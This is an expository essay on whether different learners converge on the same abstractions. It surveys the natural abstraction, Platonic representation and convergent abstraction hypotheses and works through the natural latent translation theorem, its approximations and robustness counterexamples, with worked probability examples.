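# How far learners' convergence on the same abstractions depends on shared data, tasks, scale and senses

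## What the convergence hypotheses claim and which conditions they carry

Convergence hypotheses are claims that different learners come to describe the world with the same concepts. A learner here is any system that builds a model of its surroundings from observations, such as a person, an animal or a neural network. Three prominent versions come from artificial intelligence research: the natural abstraction hypothesis (2021), the Platonic representation hypothesis (2024) and the convergent abstraction hypothesis (2026). They differ in how much two learners must have in common before we should expect them to share concepts.

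### The temperature of a gas

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules. A complete description would give the position and velocity of each one, while a thermometer gives a single number. Temperature is an abstraction, a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest.

A latent variable is a quantity that a learner never observes but that explains patterns among its observables, the variables it can register directly or through instruments. Temperature is a latent variable for people, who can observe the height of a column of mercury, the size of a balloon and how warm a hand feels. These observables tend to change together, and a learner that supposes one hidden quantity behind them can predict each from the others.

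A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph of the balloon, into a long list of numbers that record the activity of its internal units. This list is the network's representation of the input. Latent variables such as temperature are not labelled in it, but the network tracks temperature to the extent that someone can work out the temperature from the numbers. Two networks can both do this with quite different representations, much as two weather stations can record the same temperature, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Claims about shared abstractions and shared representations are therefore closely related, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

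Temperature is the standard example in this literature because there is a physical argument that nearly any observer will end up using it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gives the argument in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of a research programme on abstraction. When molecules in a box collide, each collision multiplies any uncertainty an observer has about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a slight error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. But collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, the best available forecast is a standard statistical distribution that depends only on those three quantities, and temperature can stand in for the energy. The chaos is a property of the gas, so the same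 limit applies to a human, an alien and a superintelligence, however their minds work.

The argument does assume that the observer measures with less than perfect precision and wants to know what the gas will do later. Both assumptions are very mild. People dispute whether learners agree on apples, tools and promises under similarly mild assumptions, as they do on temperature, or only under much stronger ones.

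### The natural abstraction hypothesis

LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, reproduces Wentworth's 2021 wording of the natural abstraction hypothesis on its *Natural Abstraction* page. The hypothesis makes one claim about the world and one about learners. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that these low-dimensional summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same summaries.

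"Far away" means roughly that influence from a small region has to pass through a series of nested shells to reach an observer. Noise destroys most of the detail on the way, and whatever survives is all that a distant observer could learn about the region, or would need. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the example of a water bottle, which contains about a mole of particles, though six numbers fix its position and orientation and a few more cover the lid. Wentworth has tried to make this idea exact with theorems on natural latents, which are latent variables that make parts of a system independent of one another and that a learner can read off from each part alone.

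Under this hypothesis, convergence therefore depends almost entirely on the physical system, which determines which summaries there are to find. The learner only has to come from a process that selects for good performance, such as evolution or training. Wentworth has also argued that something like this must hold fairly often, or science could not work the way it does.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how wide the "wide variety" is, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not explicitly address the question yet. This was still roughly true in 2025. *The Plan* separates a "territory-first" approach, in which researchers look for properties of physical systems that favour certain abstractions, from a "mind-first" approach, in which they would train networks of several designs on several datasets and look for what the networks represent in common. Wentworth describes the second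 as much less well understood.

One of Wentworth's arguments for the half about learners is that a child can pick up the word "apple" from one or two examples. Learning the category by brute force, by considering every possible way to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, would take on the order of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples, so the child must start with a short list of candidate concepts. That seems right, but the child and the adult who teaches the word have the same kind of brain, the same senses and the same surroundings. The argument shows that human learners start with a narrow set of candidates, but not whether a very different learner would start with the same set.

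### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. An image and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and the paper conjectures that networks learning from either kind of input form the same representation of the underlying reality.

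Here the world contributes the probabilities with which events occur and occur together. The learners contribute more than they do in Wentworth's version, because Huh and colleagues rest the convergence on three pressures that grow as networks grow:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so a network that must handle more tasks has less room to be idiosyncratic.
- If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
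- Deep networks lean towards simple solutions, and larger ones lean that way more strongly.

This claim is about what large, general networks are converging towards, so differences between small or specialised networks, however great, don't refute it.

A proof about an idealised world supports the claim. The world in question is a sequence of discrete events $z_1, \dots, z_T$. A camera turns each event into an image and a writer turns each event into a sentence, always one-to-one, so that every observation identifies its event exactly. The learners are "contrastive": each learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random, and it does this by assigning a vector to every observation. The basic idea of the proof is:

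- The best vectors are those whose inner product equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, $K(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$. Here $P$ comes from counting which observations occur together within a fixed window of time, and $K$ measures how much more often two of them do so than chance would produce.
- Relabelling events one-to-one leaves all the probabilities alone. If image $x_a$ and sentence $y_a$ both stand for event $z_a$, then $K(x_a, x_b) = K(z_a, z_b) = K(y_a, y_b)$.
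- The image learner and the text learner therefore arrange the events in the same way, although neither has had access to the other's data.

The proof assumes that the two learners sample the same events at the same frequencies, count co-occurrence over the same window of time, solve the same kind of task, and have senses that lose no information. If the frequencies or the window differ between them, the equality in the second step can fail. The informal hypothesis covers learners with different data, objectives and modalities, but the proof covers only differences in modality, and only when the modalities are lossless.

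Huh and colleagues present their proof as one candidate for what the shared model might be, and they concede that it fails when observation loses information. Language may not convey what watching a total solar eclipse is like, for example, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a more careful version, in which agreement between two networks is limited by the information their inputs share and by each network's capacity. They exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also acknowledge that networks may look alike partly because researchers keep designing them to imitate people and to run on the same hardware.

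### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026) starts from biology. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved strikingly similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and they pair it with contingency. The shark's shape depends on having a spine, and squid and octopuses, which also hunt in the sea but have no spine, look nothing like it.

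Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposes that learners converge on the same abstractions when they face similar data and similar selection pressures, try to do similar things, and have only a limited range of workable solutions. Some of these pressures are universal. All computation uses energy, so every learner gains from compressing what it knows. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has around $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, and treating the apple as an object with a position and a momentum replaces nearly all of them. Kulveit therefore expects almost anything that models the world to develop the concepts of arithmetic and of bodies in space.

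Other abstractions depend on learners having more in common. Kulveit distinguishes between sharing physics, scale (human models of the world centre on about a metre, a second and a kilogram), sensors, and a human and linguistic environment. Aliens who share more of these with us should also share more of our abstractions. If they are subject to the same physics, they should discover geometry and causal structure. If they also live at our scale and act in similar surroundings, they should have categories like liquids, containers, tools and obstacles. They would probably have to study Earth or learn from human data to acquire the concepts of chairs, money and promises.

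On this view, convergence also depends on a learner's internal design. Kulveit gives the example of an image classifier that labels ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but labels an apple a toaster after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once, and the resulting categories were much closer to human ones. Kulveit infers that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like visual categories only if some constraint ties different resolutions together.

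Kulveit thus accepts that convergence happens and treats it as a fact about learning under shared pressures, which may or may not reflect a fact about the world. Most of the existing evidence therefore cannot distinguish this hypothesis from Wentworth's, because both predict that similar systems will agree. Testing between them requires learners that differ in some important way.

*Unconditional convergence* is the claim that sufficiently capable learners share abstractions whatever their data, objectives, scale of observation and senses. *Conditional convergence* is the claim that learners share abstractions only to the extent that stated features of their situation overlap. Kulveit's hypothesis is explicitly conditional. Huh and colleagues state an unconditional hypothesis but prove a conditional result. Wentworth's position is the closest of the three to unconditional convergence, and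 an exchange in November 2024 showed how close it is.

### The 2024 exchange and the charge of triviality

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) asks when a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis would accept two systems' failure to share an abstraction as evidence against it. Harwood works through four cases in which the defender would have a ready excuse for not doing so.

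Learners with different sensors can form different abstractions without counting against the hypothesis. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the abstraction "blue". The same is true of learners with different experience. No one would expect an inhabitant of North Sentinel Island who has never encountered a computer to have the abstraction "laptop". But if the islander moved to a city, programmed for ten hours a day and still lacked that abstraction, this would need an explanation.

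A defender of the hypothesis can also attribute a failure to converge to differences in pressures or physical limits. A program with plenty of memory can store the right action for every possible situation without grouping any of them together, while a program under pressure to be short has to find categories, as Harwood shows with a small game played on a grid of pixels. A tarantula will not acquire the abstraction "Bulgaria", however much it is exposed to Bulgarian history. Goals also affect which abstractions a learner forms. Mice presumably have an abstraction for the vibrations of a cat approaching from behind, and honeybees have one for the dance that tells them where nectar is, but people have neither by default. The defender can count people's ability to learn the bees' code in favour of the hypothesis. Harwood responds that people learned it only because some of them set out to understand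 bees, and that even they needed years of study, which does not fit the phrase "naturally converge" well.

If all the excuses are added to the hypothesis as conditions, it becomes the claim that a wide variety of systems will converge on the same abstractions, provided they have similar sensors, environments, pressures, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this comes dangerously close to the post's "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which is that systems will converge if they are identical in every respect.

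Harwood also suggests how a defender could respond. One option is to claim only that *some* natural abstractions exist, and then produce one that persists through every change of sensor, pressure and goal. Commenters offered the counting numbers, and "atom", "food" and "agent". Those are decent candidates, but they offer limited help with a particular concept, since two learners that both count may still disagree about what a promise is. Another option is to measure properly how similar learners' abstractions are. Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood prompted the post, suggested that small changes in goals might shift a learner's abstractions only slightly, so that a large shift would require exponentially different goals. Harwood knew of no work that had established this. A defender could also claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions without claiming that most learners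 will find it. Someone would then have to prove separately that successful agents must use that set.

Wentworth replied in the comments, and did not accept most of the conditions.

No one disputed that the hypothesis requires systems to interact with mostly the same environment, and that differences that come from selection in different environments provide little evidence for or against it.

Wentworth disagreed about sensors, arguing that learners with different sensors can still converge but need greater capability to do so. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all four became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew.

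Wentworth rejected the conditions on pressures and goals even more firmly, and named a failure to converge across different pressures, constraints or goals as one of the most canonical results that would falsify the hypothesis. The hypothesis still requires that the pressures, goals and environment together reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and that the system actually acquire them.

Harwood asked whether the universe makes it impossible to model the world without natural abstractions. On Wentworth's account, a learner can do so, but not both efficiently and correctly. It can reason particle by particle and be right, but this takes an exponential amount of computation or data. If it instead uses an abstraction that fits the world poorly, it will make wrong predictions.

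The last part of the reply is about weak learners. Wentworth holds that any given environment has a specific, *discrete* set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent can use nearly all of them, picking some up only when it needs them. A narrow or weak agent uses a subset, and similar sensors or goals make two agents' subsets more alike. So the hypothesis makes predictions even about feeble learners. Take the gas again. One learner that tracks temperature and another that tracks only volume would be no embarrassment, because each has drawn a different item from the same list. A whole range of learners, each using a slightly different blend of the molecular details and each predicting about as cheaply and accurately as the next, would be a serious problem. (Units of measurement are not a counterexample. As one commenter pointed out, cultures have used metres, yards, cubits and stadia,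 and what they share is distance.)

This largely answers the charge of triviality. Wentworth reduces four conditions to two, a mostly shared environment and general competence, and neither requires the learners to resemble each other inside. But a defender could use the competence condition to dismiss counterexamples, by saying that any learner lacking a supposedly natural abstraction was not general enough. The claim stays testable only if someone measures competence by what the learner can do, before looking at its abstractions. The shared-environment condition is also loose, because two learners can inhabit the same world and see very different samples of it. Wentworth asserted discreteness in the exchange without arguing for it, and the gas example makes it plausible only for gases.

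In 2026, a commenter on Kulveit's post raised the same worry from the opposite direction, arguing that the pressures behind convergence have to be more or less universal, namely pressure to predict well and to use time and memory sparingly. If learners need to share more than that, the commenter wrote, then "we have lost the kind of strength that I care about". The commenter also complained that Kulveit had not made clear how an abstraction that is a feature of the world differs from one that many similarly pressured learners use. That complaint is fair where only the two universal pressures are at work. If every efficient predictor arrives at temperature, it hardly matters whether we call temperature a feature of the gas or of the predictors. But the two kinds of abstraction differ when some further pressure produces the agreement, for instance when two chatbots share a category because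 human raters rewarded both of them for using it.

Alignment researchers want the strong version because they hope to apply it to systems unlike themselves. If many kinds of mind converge on the same abstractions, then, as Wentworth told AXRP, people should be able to look inside a neural network and find concepts they recognise. *The Plan* builds on this by proposing to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, find a good target among them, and redirect the system's search towards it. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page on the research directions of the group Dovetail, argues that if the environment determines abstractions, a system's world model is more likely to contain a usable representation of human values for an optimiser to aim at. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry, part of a survey of AI safety research, also lists inspecting a system's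 safety properties among the uses. These uses become riskier if agreement depends on conditions that an advanced AI might not meet, and Kulveit's main worry is that agreement on the concept of goodness may depend on such conditions.

### Four overlaps to check

Harwood's conditions, Kulveit's kinds of shared environment and the premises of Huh and colleagues' proof suggest four factors to compare in any two learners: their data, their tasks, the scale at which they observe, and their senses. Competence is assumed throughout, since even Wentworth requires it. A fair test of unconditional convergence therefore takes two learners in the same world, both broadly capable on independent measures, and varies one of the four factors.

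The role of shared **data** could be tested by training two networks with the same design and objective, each on its own collection of data from the same world. If the networks agreed closely when the collections overlapped but much less when they did not, and making the networks larger and better did not close the gap, the agreement would have come from the shared sample.

Wentworth has already named the result that would count against convergence across different **tasks**. Two learners would receive the same inputs, pursue different objectives and become good at a wide range of things, yet form abstractions that neither could easily translate into the other's. A difference between two narrow specialists would not count, because all parties expect it.

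**Scale** bears on convergence through coarse-graining, the grouping of many fine states into one coarser state. Suppose one learner observes a fluid molecule by molecule and another observes only its bulk flow. The second forms abstractions such as pressure and vortex. If the first learned to predict the fluid very well over long times and distances, under real limits on computation, without ever forming anything equivalent, then learners would form these abstractions only if they started near the bulk level of description.

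If the black-and-white system lacks "blue", that is only weak evidence against convergence, because capable learners can build instruments to detect what their senses miss, as people did with radio waves. Stronger evidence would be two learners with different senses that grow more capable and have some indirect way to detect what the other perceives, but whose agreement still stops rising at the level set by the information their original inputs shared.

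## What the natural latent theorems assume two learners share

The main mathematical support for the natural abstraction hypothesis is a result about translating between two learners' concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two idealised learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. The paper shows when Alice can be sure that one of her latents has a counterpart in Bob's model, even if she can't look inside that model. Most of the premises require Alice and Bob to have something in common already, so the result is conditional on what they share.

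### Same predictions, different latents

Two models can make the same predictions about every possible observation and still have entirely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Suppose Alice and Bob both study a long series of flips of a bent coin. Alice explains the flips with a single latent variable, the coin's bias. Bob could instead memorise the first half of the series and use it to predict the second half. His forecasts would be as good as hers, although no single number in his model would represent the bias.

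Wentworth and Lorell split the observables into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These might be two regions of a gas, or one region at two different times. Alice has a model $M^A$, which gives a joint probability distribution over $X_1$, $X_2$ and her latent $\Lambda^A$. Bob has a model $M^B$ with a latent $\Lambda^B$. The two models must agree on the observables:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

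Each latent must also account for everything that connects the two parts. For Alice, and likewise for Bob,

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda^A] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda^A]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda^A]$$

The second condition, *mediation*, is that once Alice knows the latent's value, $X_1$ gives her no further information about $X_2$. The coin's bias mediates between the two halves of the series because the flips are independent given the bias.

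The other key condition is *redundancy*. A latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the two parts if each part alone is enough to fix its value, which means that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, since you can tell the colour from any patch of the frame.

A mediator has to contain everything the two parts share, but it can also contain unrelated information, such as the result of a die roll. A redundant latent contains only information that is fully present in both parts, and may omit some of it. For example, whether a gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant over two regions of the gas, but it doesn't mediate between them, because it discards most of what one region's temperature reveals about the other's. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of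 a gas in a sealed container is, to a very good approximation, a natural latent over two well-separated regions of the gas.

### The translation theorem

Everything else follows from one theorem: if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), pictures the mediator as a pipe between the two parts. If both parts contain some piece of information, it must have gone through the pipe. The exact version has a short proof:

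1. Fix any value $\lambda$ of the mediator. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent.
2. Functions of independent variables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
3. By redundancy, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, since both are $\Lambda'$. So, given $\lambda$, $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself.
4. Only a constant can be independent of itself. If $\Lambda'$ had two possible values, independence would give some positive probability to $f_1(X_1)$ having one value while $f_2(X_2)$ had the other, and they never differ.
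5. Each $\lambda$ therefore goes with exactly one value of $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

Suppose Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ is natural. It is then redundant, and Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ is a mediator by assumption, so $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$. Anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's, whichever mediating latent Bob has, even the memorised coin flips.

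Naturality is also necessary. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob could use. $X_1$ itself is a mediator, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$ again. Bob could therefore use $X_1$ as his latent, and the guarantee then requires $\Lambda^A$ to be a function of $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_2$ as well. That is redundancy, and together with mediation it makes Alice's latent natural. (Mediation has to be a premise here, because a constant is a function of anything and would get the guarantee for free.)

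The guarantee only goes one way, so Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's model cannot express. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in the labels on their values.

### Approximation

Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. It uses conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid X)$, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $Y$ that remain for someone who knows $X$. If $X$ determines $Y$ this is zero, and if $Y$ is a fair coin flip unrelated to $X$ it is one bit. The redundancy errors are $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. The mediation error is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that the two parts still carry about each other once we know the mediator. The theorem becomes

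$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

Carol, a third character in the paper, has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The first batch's majority is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. Given the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remains, nearly all of it from coins that are very close to fair. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the inequality it determines the first batch's majority to within 0.058 bits.

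The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. For example, a thousand rolls of a die give a poor bound on how well they determine a shared latent if each roll is a separate observable, but a much better one if the rolls are grouped into two halves of 500.

### What each premise requires

None of the premises is about how Alice and Bob are built or what they want. This fits Wentworth's reply to Harwood, in which he refused to make convergence conditional on similar goals. But the premises do depend indirectly on all four overlaps from the previous section.

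| Premise | What it requires of the two learners | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Common observables | Both models include $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Senses, or instruments that replace them |
| Agreement on observables | Both models give each combination of values the same probability | Data |
| Common split | Both divide the observations into the same two parts | Scale |
| Mediation by both latents | Each latent accounts for everything that connects the parts | Task |
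| Redundancy of Alice's latent | Nothing of Bob; each part must fix the latent's value | None, but it depends on the split |

Two learners can agree on observables without having identical datasets. If they have separate large samples of the same process, they should end up with nearly the same distribution. They won't if one has seen only arctic weather and the other only tropical weather, however much data each has.

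The choice of split can change the natural latent even when the world and the learners' predictions stay the same. Suppose there are four observed bits, two of them copies of a fair bit $B$ and two of them copies of an independent fair bit $C$. If we split them into two parts that each contain one copy of $B$ and one of $C$, the natural latent is the pair $(B, C)$. If one part has both copies of $B$ and the other has both copies of $C$, the parts are independent and the natural latent is empty. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a split. For a gas, separate regions are an obvious choice, though which large-scale variables to use is a separate question. It's much less obvious how to split up the evidence for a concept like "promise".

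Whether a learner's internal variables satisfy the mediation condition depends partly on its task. A learner that has to predict $X_2$ from $X_1$ needs to represent what connects them. A network that only sorts emails into spam and non-spam can discard most of what connects two paragraphs of an email, so its internal variables needn't mediate between the paragraphs. If they don't, the theorem gives Alice no guarantee about what those variables contain.

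Alice and Bob only have to agree on some observables and can disagree about everything else. Mediation is a condition on each learner's model, so the theorem would still apply if both had the same mistaken view of the world.

But the theorem doesn't give Alice a way to find the function that translates Bob's latent into hers, and it doesn't show that learners will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they should tend to. Any other mediator contains at least as much information as a natural latent, so a learner that has to compress the information it uses for prediction should tend to use the natural one. Any redundant latent is a function of the natural one, so a learner that can't rely on any single input should tend to track the natural one too. This argument is plausible, but it depends on what pressures the learner is under.

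### One bit in three situations

In this example, Alice and Bob can both look through the front and back windows of a house. The variable $B$ is whether it is raining, $U_1$ is whether a car is parked in front, and $U_2$ is whether a neighbour's light is on at the back. All three are independent fair bits. Alice's latent is $B$ throughout, and she and Bob always assign the same probabilities to what the windows will show.

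Suppose first that both windows are clean, so that $X_1 = (B, U_1)$ and $X_2 = (B, U_2)$. Each window shows whether it is raining, so $B$ is redundant. Given the rain, the car and the light are independent, so $B$ also mediates, which makes it natural. Bob may have a more elaborate latent, such as "raining, and the car is there", but any latent that mediates between the windows must determine $B$.

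If a screen over the back window hides the weather and leaves only the light visible, then $X_2 = U_2$ and the two windows are independent. Bob's latent can then be a constant, which lacks the whole bit $B$. He still sees the rain through the front window and gives it the right probability, but he can treat it as just another detail of that view, like the car. $B$ still mediates, but it is no longer redundant, because $H(B \mid U_2) = 1$.

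Finally, replace the screen with glass so dirty that it hides the light and gives the wrong impression of the weather one time in ten. $X_2$ is now $B$ flipped with probability 0.1. Bob could use $X_2$ itself as his latent, since either part always mediates. What he then lacks is

$$H(B \mid X_2) = -0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

This is also the worst case. $X_1$ determines $B$ exactly and Bob's latent mediates exactly, so the only error on the right-hand side of the inequality is the 0.469 bits. Bob's latent can therefore lack up to 0.469 bits of Alice's one-bit concept, even though Alice and Bob agree about every probability.

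### When a natural latent exists

The dirty window is more typical than the clean ones. The probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$ can be written as a table with a row for each value of $X_1$, a column for each value of $X_2$, and the probability of each combination in its cell. An exact natural latent exists only if the nonzero cells can be arranged into separate rectangular blocks, with the row and column independent of each other inside each block. The natural latent is then the label of the block. With clean windows, there is one block for rain and one for no rain. If the view through the back window is sometimes wrong, every cell has some probability and the two blocks merge into one.

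*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates natural latents to two measures from 1970s information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most informative variable that can be computed with certainty from either of two variables alone. Wyner common information is the least information a third variable can hold about the pair if knowing it makes the two independent. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much information two variables share, is at least the first and at most the second. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For a fair bit and a copy flipped 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner value is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and the Wyner value is 0.873 bits. No information can be recovered with certainty from each bit separately, and fully explaining their correlation takes more information than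 they share. Replacing a perfect copy with a random bit just 1% of the time lowers the Gács–Körner value from one bit to zero, while the mutual information is still 0.955 bits.

In practice, almost every natural latent is approximate, and the approximation is better when each part gives more information about the latent. Two single flips of a bent coin have no good natural latent, because one flip reveals very little about the bias. Two regions of a gas have a much better one, their temperature, because each region contains enough molecules to determine it precisely.

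Even with plenty of data, some error can remain. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows this for two noisy measurements that jointly follow a bell curve. It uses a more lenient measure of redundancy error, which is how much more you would learn about the latent by adding the second measurement to the first. If the latent must mediate exactly, this error approaches half a bit per measurement as the correlation approaches 1, and it drops to zero only when the measurements are identical. Allowing some mediation error helps, but as the correlation approaches 1, the larger of the two errors still can't go below about a fifth of a bit.

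The same half bit appears when Alice and Bob each get their own long run of rolls of a biased die. Adding Bob's run to Alice's would double her sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias, which would give her half a bit of information however long the runs are. I don't think this damages the hypothesis much, because half a bit is a lot for a yes-or-no concept but very little for a quantity that both learners can measure to twenty binary digits.

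### Learners whose predictions differ slightly

No two real learners assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, so we would like a theorem showing that learners with slightly different predictions have slightly different natural latents. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) rules out the obvious version of this theorem.

The post measures the difference between two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$. This is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation provides for $P$ over $Q$ when $P$ is correct. In the counterexample, a cable takes a random message of one million bits, $X_1$, and delivers an output of the same length, $X_2$. The output is a perfect copy of the message if the cable works, and unrelated noise if it's broken. Alice assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the cable being broken, while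 Bob assigns that probability to the cable working.

Either of them would need about 50 bits of evidence to adopt the other's view, so the divergence is about 50 bits in each direction, which is tiny next to a million-bit message. Alice's natural latent is the message itself. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is roughly $2^{-50} \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or about a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is empty. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents satisfy the theory's conditions almost perfectly, yet they differ by a million bits. With a longer message and smaller doubts, this gap can become exponentially larger than the divergence.

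Alice and Bob arguably differ more than slightly, since they have opposite expectations about what will come out of the cable, and one message would settle the matter. Wentworth concedes that the two distributions are intuitively very different. One commenter pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity, and doubted that two networks trained on somewhat different data differ in the way Alice and Bob do.

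Suppose instead that Bob also expects the cable to work, but gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to its being broken. The divergence between his model and Alice's is now less than a twentieth of a bit in either direction. The message has a redundancy error of about 1,000 bits in Bob's model, compared with a billionth of a bit in Alice's. Bob's error is far larger than the divergence would suggest, but it is still only a thousandth of the message, so in this case a small disagreement does proportionally small damage.

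A lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell helps to show what goes wrong in the original counterexample. Suppose Bob's latent mediates *exactly* in his own model, and the divergence of his distribution from Alice's is $\delta = D_{KL}(P_A \,\|\, P_B)$. The lemma implies that his latent still mediates under Alice's probabilities, with an error of at most $\delta$. Putting this into the earlier inequality gives

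$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; \delta + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2)$$

So with an exact mediator, such as one that records whether the cable works and, if it does, what the message was, Bob would lack only about 50 of Alice's million bits. Translation fails because Bob's empty latent leaves out the working cable, which he considers practically impossible. Leaving it out saves him a million-bit concept and adds a billionth of a bit of mediation error. This suggests that translation between real learners can fail in situations that one learner treats as normal and the other considers too unlikely to need a concept. Any learner with limited memory will have left out many such situations.

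### Repairs and extensions

One repair is to construct the latent by a fixed method that works for any distribution. The method, *resampling*, draws a new value for each part from its distribution given the other parts. In the cable example, Alice's resampled latent almost always contains the message and Bob's is almost always noise, so the two still differ in content by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each *value* of the latent would imply about the observables. In July 2024, Wentworth proved that a bound of this kind holds in general. The bound grows with the number of parts, and he called it mediocre.

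Another approach is to look for latents that work under both distributions at once. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) began from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. Suppose a latent is approximately natural over a weighted mixture of several distributions, and small changes in the weights leave its errors unchanged. Then it is also approximately natural over each distribution. The error for each one can be as large as the mixture's error divided by that distribution's weight. If a distribution's weight is $2^{-50}$, and the mixture's error is a billionth of a bit, the error for that distribution could be as large as about a million bits, so the result is only useful when every distribution has a substantial weight. Applying it also requires access to both learners' distributions.

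*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) instead considers idealised reasoners that weigh every computable explanation of their data and favour those with short programs. Wentworth regards this version as robust, unlike the ordinary one. However, it appears to require both reasoners to see the same data points. If so, it replaces the requirement that they agree on predictions with a stricter requirement that they share data.

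The most recent extension concerns latents that the observables never fully determine. In an example from the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a foggy mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature of a room. Once we have seen the mirror, checking our skin may add almost nothing to what we know about the temperature, but we still don't know the temperature itself. This makes temperature a *stochastic* natural latent, which satisfies the lenient form of redundancy but not the strict form that the translation theorem uses. We would like to replace it with a *deterministic* one that either observation nearly determines, such as whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror.

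The 2025 post announced a proof that a stochastic latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one with comparable error, but one step turned out to be invalid. A computer-checked proof, produced with the help of language models, followed in August 2026. It shows that for any stochastic latent over two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a fixed constant times as large. The constant was first 1,771, and further AI-assisted work soon reduced it to 96. Even with 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below one bit only when the stochastic latent's total error is about a hundredth of a bit or less.

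## Measuring agreement between learners: the case of image and text models

The translation theorem compares latent variables that someone has already identified. Nobody can list the latent variables in a real neural network, so researchers usually measure *representational similarity* instead, which is how alike two networks arrange the same inputs internally. The most closely studied case compares networks trained only on images with networks trained only on text. Their data differ in modality but describe many of the same things.

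Since 2024, several groups have compared largely the same networks and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the networks are converging. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the groups measured agreement.

### From paired inputs to a score

A comparison starts with paired inputs, such as photographs and their captions. The image network receives only the photographs and the text network only the captions, but the pairing lets us treat a photograph and its caption as the same input.

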